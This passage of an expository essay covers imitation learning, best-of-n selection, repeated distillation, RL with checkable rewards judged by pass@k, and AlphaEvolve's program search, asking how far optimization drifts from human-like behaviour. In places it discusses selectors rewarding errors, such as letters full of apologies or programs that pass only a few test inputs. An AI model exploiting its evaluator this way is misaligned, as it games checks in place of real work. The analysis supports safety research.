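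Suppose a shopkeeper's accounts are overdrawn 0.1% of the time. A policy with a largest ratio of 20 enters any state at most 20 times as often as the shopkeeper does, so it can leave the accounts overdrawn at most 2% of the time, however many actions it takes. If the shopkeeper would never enter some state, any policy that enters it has an infinite ratio, so the method rules that policy out.

The best policy under this rule needs only the current state and the step number as inputs, and a computer can find it in polynomial time. The guarantee assumes that hidden harm comes from individual states and adds up over time. The method can limit harm from a pattern, such as paying one debt with another for months, only if each state's description records that history. It also needs a complete list of states, which nobody has for writing letters or running a business.

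### Situations missing from the human data

The figure of 80 in a million assumes that the imitator's error rate stays the same throughout the letter. But each choice changes the text the imitator continues. After fourteen apologies, the letter is unlike almost any in its training data, so the imitator has to extrapolate when it generates the next candidates. An error rate measured on ordinary letters may no longer apply.

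Imitators can drift into unfamiliar situations even without a selector. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why with a simple model. The imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and after its first mistake it never gets back on track. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)<sup>t−1</sup>.

With a 1% error rate, this imitator loses an average of 2.0 steps of a 20-step task and 7.2 steps of a 40-step task. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the losses would be 0.2 and 0.4 steps. When errors are rare, the loss grows roughly with the square of the task's length. The paper proves that without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid this growth, even one that can interact with the demonstrator during training.

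*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the classic version of this result, from Ross and colleagues in 2011, to language models that operate websites. A per-step error rate of ε can lead to a total loss on the order of εT² over T steps, unless the training data cover the situations the learner itself reaches. DAgger, which *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) adapts to language models, collects such data by letting the learner act and having a teacher show what to do in the situations the learner reaches.

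For the shop, this would mean asking clerks to continue letters that the selector had already led away from what clerks usually write. Their continuations would give the imitator human data for situations its training data doesn't cover. The shop would need new data whenever it changed the selector, because a different selector leads to different situations. The method helps only where a good next step can repair an earlier mistake.

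A more recent result is kinder to imitators. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) considers a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and an imitator that searches a fixed list of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's. With high probability, the imitator falls short of the demonstrator by at most a constant times

R · log(P/δ)/N,

where R is the largest total reward a task can give, P is the number of candidate policies, N is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The length of the task does not appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the shortfall is about 0.17% of the largest reward, ignoring the constant, whether the task has twenty steps or two thousand.

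The two results are compatible. If the imitator needs a separate rule for every step, the number of candidate policies multiplies with each step, so the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to the task's length. If the largest total reward also grows with the length, the two together again give quadratic growth. That is therefore a worst case, and an imitator that can reuse what it learns from one step to the next may avoid it.

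The training loss also matters. When training stops a little short of the best fit, an imitator trained to minimize the number of mismatched actions can again do worse on longer tasks. Logarithmic loss, which language model developers already use, keeps the bound independent of length.

Robot experiments also suggest that more data can reduce the effect of compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines how many predicted actions a robot should carry out before it observes its surroundings again and makes a new prediction. With only 100 demonstrations, compounding errors strongly affected the best number of actions and favored observing less often. With 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, they had a modest effect.

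None of this theory covers a selector, which departs from the demonstrator by design. In the letter with fourteen apologies, the imitator made no errors, and its predictions matched the clerks' at every step until the letter became unusual. More demonstrations of ordinary letters would not have kept the letter ordinary. A selector can also steer back towards situations like those in the demonstrations, as search did when it stopped the chess imitator Allie from giving away pieces, but only if doing so scores higher.

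### Training on the winners

The shop can also repeat selection by training a new model on the selected letters and then selecting from that model. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) describe one such step, which they call best-of-n distillation. They aimed to save computation, since a distilled model produces similar letters with one draft each instead of the n drafts that best-of-n needs.

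For each prompt, the method draws extra samples from the original model (16 in the summarization experiment) to estimate what share of them a given output beats. Training then moves the new model towards the best-of-n distribution by reducing a mixture of the two directions of KL divergence. One direction encourages the model to cover everything that best-of-n returns, and the other concentrates it on what best-of-n returns most often.

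The new model can then be the starting point for another round. If two letters are each the best of two, the better of them is the best of four. In general, M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single best-of-n<sup>M</sup>. The table shows how the probability of an error changes over rounds if it starts at one in a million and the error always gets the top score, assuming that every round copies the best-of-2 distribution exactly.

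| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent single selection | Chance of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 2 | 0.0002% |
| 10 | Best of 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | Best of 32,768 | 3.2% |
| 20 | Best of 1,048,576 | 65% |

Each round of selection looks mild by itself, so a developer who checks only that each model stays close to the previous one would miss the accumulated change. But working in rounds also gives the developer a chance to catch the error while it is still rare. After ten rounds, someone who reads 3,000 drafts has a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, whereas reading 3,000 drafts from the original model would almost certainly have revealed nothing. Once the error is found, the developer could correct the selector and go back to an earlier model.

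Sessa and colleagues compared repeated rounds of best-of-2 or best-of-4 distillation with single distillations of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. The reward leveled off with single distillations, sooner for smaller n, but kept rising with repeated rounds. The trade-off between reward and KL divergence was essentially the same for both approaches. The rewards were the selector's own scores, so they don't show whether the summaries still resembled human ones.

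Repeated selection is exactly equivalent to a single selection with a larger n only if each round reproduces the selected distribution exactly. A trained network only approximates the distribution it learns from, and it may add probability to outputs that best-of-n never favored. The next round then selects among those outputs as well.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards runs a similar cycle hundreds or thousands of times. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If training only amplifies what the model already does, the base model should be able to solve the same problems with enough attempts. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether it can.

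The main measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests used true base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and gave them no worked examples.

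The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

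Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. For two competition problems, it was about as likely to write those answers as its own most typical ones. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute that repeated training stayed close to the imitator, but it comes from 16 answers to each problem. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger teacher's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every k. Those solutions came from outside the student's own samples, so the amplification limit does not apply.

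In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues tracked individual questions, with as many as 16,384 attempts each. One version of ProRL, a model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved and lost 175 that its starting model could solve. Losses exceeded gains in all eight model comparisons, although the losses were small for the largest models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which has 14 billion parameters, gained 16 questions and lost 23.

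Wu and colleagues leave open the possibility that training can reach something new, since a question can only be out of reach for a stated number of attempts. A solution with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in 16,384 samples, and training that makes it common would expand what the model can do in practice.

### The critics' evidence

One objection is that pass@k rewards lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a correct answer only if another language model judged its reasoning correct too. By ordinary pass@k, the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, caught up with a version trained by reinforcement learning. By the stricter measure, the trained version stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics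 competition.

The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva. Yue and colleagues had also checked some reasoning by hand. On the hardest solvable questions in a set of school problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it answered, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore explains some of the base models' late gains on hard competitions, but probably not all of their gains elsewhere.

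*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to training too long on problems the model can already solve. If a model gets one of eight attempts right, it will almost certainly get at least one of 256 right. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of answers. In the paper's experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised single-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

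Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. When there were no correct answers to reward, their method made the sampled wrong answers less likely, which shifted probability towards all other answers, including correct ones that had been too rare to appear. A correct answer that did not appear in 256 attempts was probably rare, but the base model may still have been able to produce it.

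Partial credit can make a larger difference. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single AIME problem that it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the final answer raised this rate to 10.2%, while rewarding each of five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. With the step rewards, the model also combined partial steps into solutions that differed from the reference.

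The experiment is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems. The original model had already solved the problem in about 5 of 128 samples (3.9%). When the researchers first trained a model to avoid the correct answer until it never appeared, training with either reward did not bring it back. They had also designed the partial credit for this one problem, which is impractical when nobody knows the solution.

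Still, the experiment illustrates how training can move far from the base model without a large change at any one step. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, a complete solution appears once in 100,000 attempts. Making each step 9 times as likely, at 90%, produces a complete solution in 59% of attempts, about 59,000 times as often. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning builds reasoning paths absent from the base model by improving sub-tasks it can already solve.

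The result also depends on the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a model partway through its initial training improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When applied after supervised fine-tuning, it mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

### Why rare successes grow or disappear

A controlled experiment helps explain why models gain some abilities in training and lose others. For *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games played by a scripted player. In one type of game, a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures it is better to try a hammer. The researchers could set exactly how often the training games showed this switch from key to hammer.

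The next step was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes a group of attempts at each game. The model can learn to switch from a group only if it switches and wins in at least one attempt. The expected number of such groups, calculated before training, predicted whether the model would learn. The chance of learning was 10% at about 10 expected groups, 50% at 35, and 90% at 80.

When the training games showed the switch in at most one of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training cut its already small probability by a quarter to a half, because the model kept earning rewards with the key. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that the games had shown once in 232 decisions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes a model losing the ability to solve some problems to the same process, in which training can reinforce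 a common wrong answer before a rare correct one has appeared.

Training on selected samples can change behavior even in situations where the new behavior was never sampled. Best-of-n cannot do this, because it only returns one of its samples. The games had nine rules like the one about the chest, and most runs learned to switch to the alternative tool for all of them or none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general habit from the other rules.

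In the studies of language models, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at producing answers that the starting model could already reach within a few thousand attempts. Exceptions appeared when the reward gave partial credit or training focused on unsolved problems. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger models with longer training. The studies also provide little evidence about human-likeness, because pass@k measures only whether at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A trained model could solve exactly the same problems as its base model in a style that no person would use.

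### Searching for programs over many generations

Evolutionary program search selects programs in every round and gives partial credit. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, people supply a starting program and an automatic evaluator. Gemini language models receive some of the best programs found so far and propose changes. The evaluator runs the changed programs, and the system keeps promising ones for later prompts.

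AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications of individual numbers when those numbers are complex. The textbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Like Strassen's method, AlphaEvolve's also speeds up the multiplication of larger matrices.

Keeping intermediate winners makes such a search feasible. Suppose a program needs fifty successive improvements, and the language model proposes the right next one once in 1,000 tries. A search that keeps each improvement before looking for the next needs about 50,000 proposals. Selecting only once, among complete series of fifty proposals, would require about 10<sup>150</sup> series to find one that gets every improvement right.

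The 48-multiplication method came from running a program that searches for such methods by numerical optimization. The language models improved that program but did not write the method themselves. The support argument applies to the text of the program, which an imitator of programmers might write, but not to whatever the program finds. A quantilizer is supposed to be unlikely to hand its task to a powerful optimizer because people would rarely do that, but programmers often write optimizers.

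The method is still human-like in the sense that a person could have written it down in 1970, and any mathematician can check it. But such methods are no longer as rare as they are among human attempts. People had gone 56 years without finding one, so a collection of them would be easy to tell from the same number of human attempts. As with AlphaGo's move 37, the selector caused this change by working correctly, because the evaluator measured what the researchers wanted. If the evaluator had tested programs on only a few inputs, the search could have kept programs that worked only on those inputs, and every later generation would have built on them.
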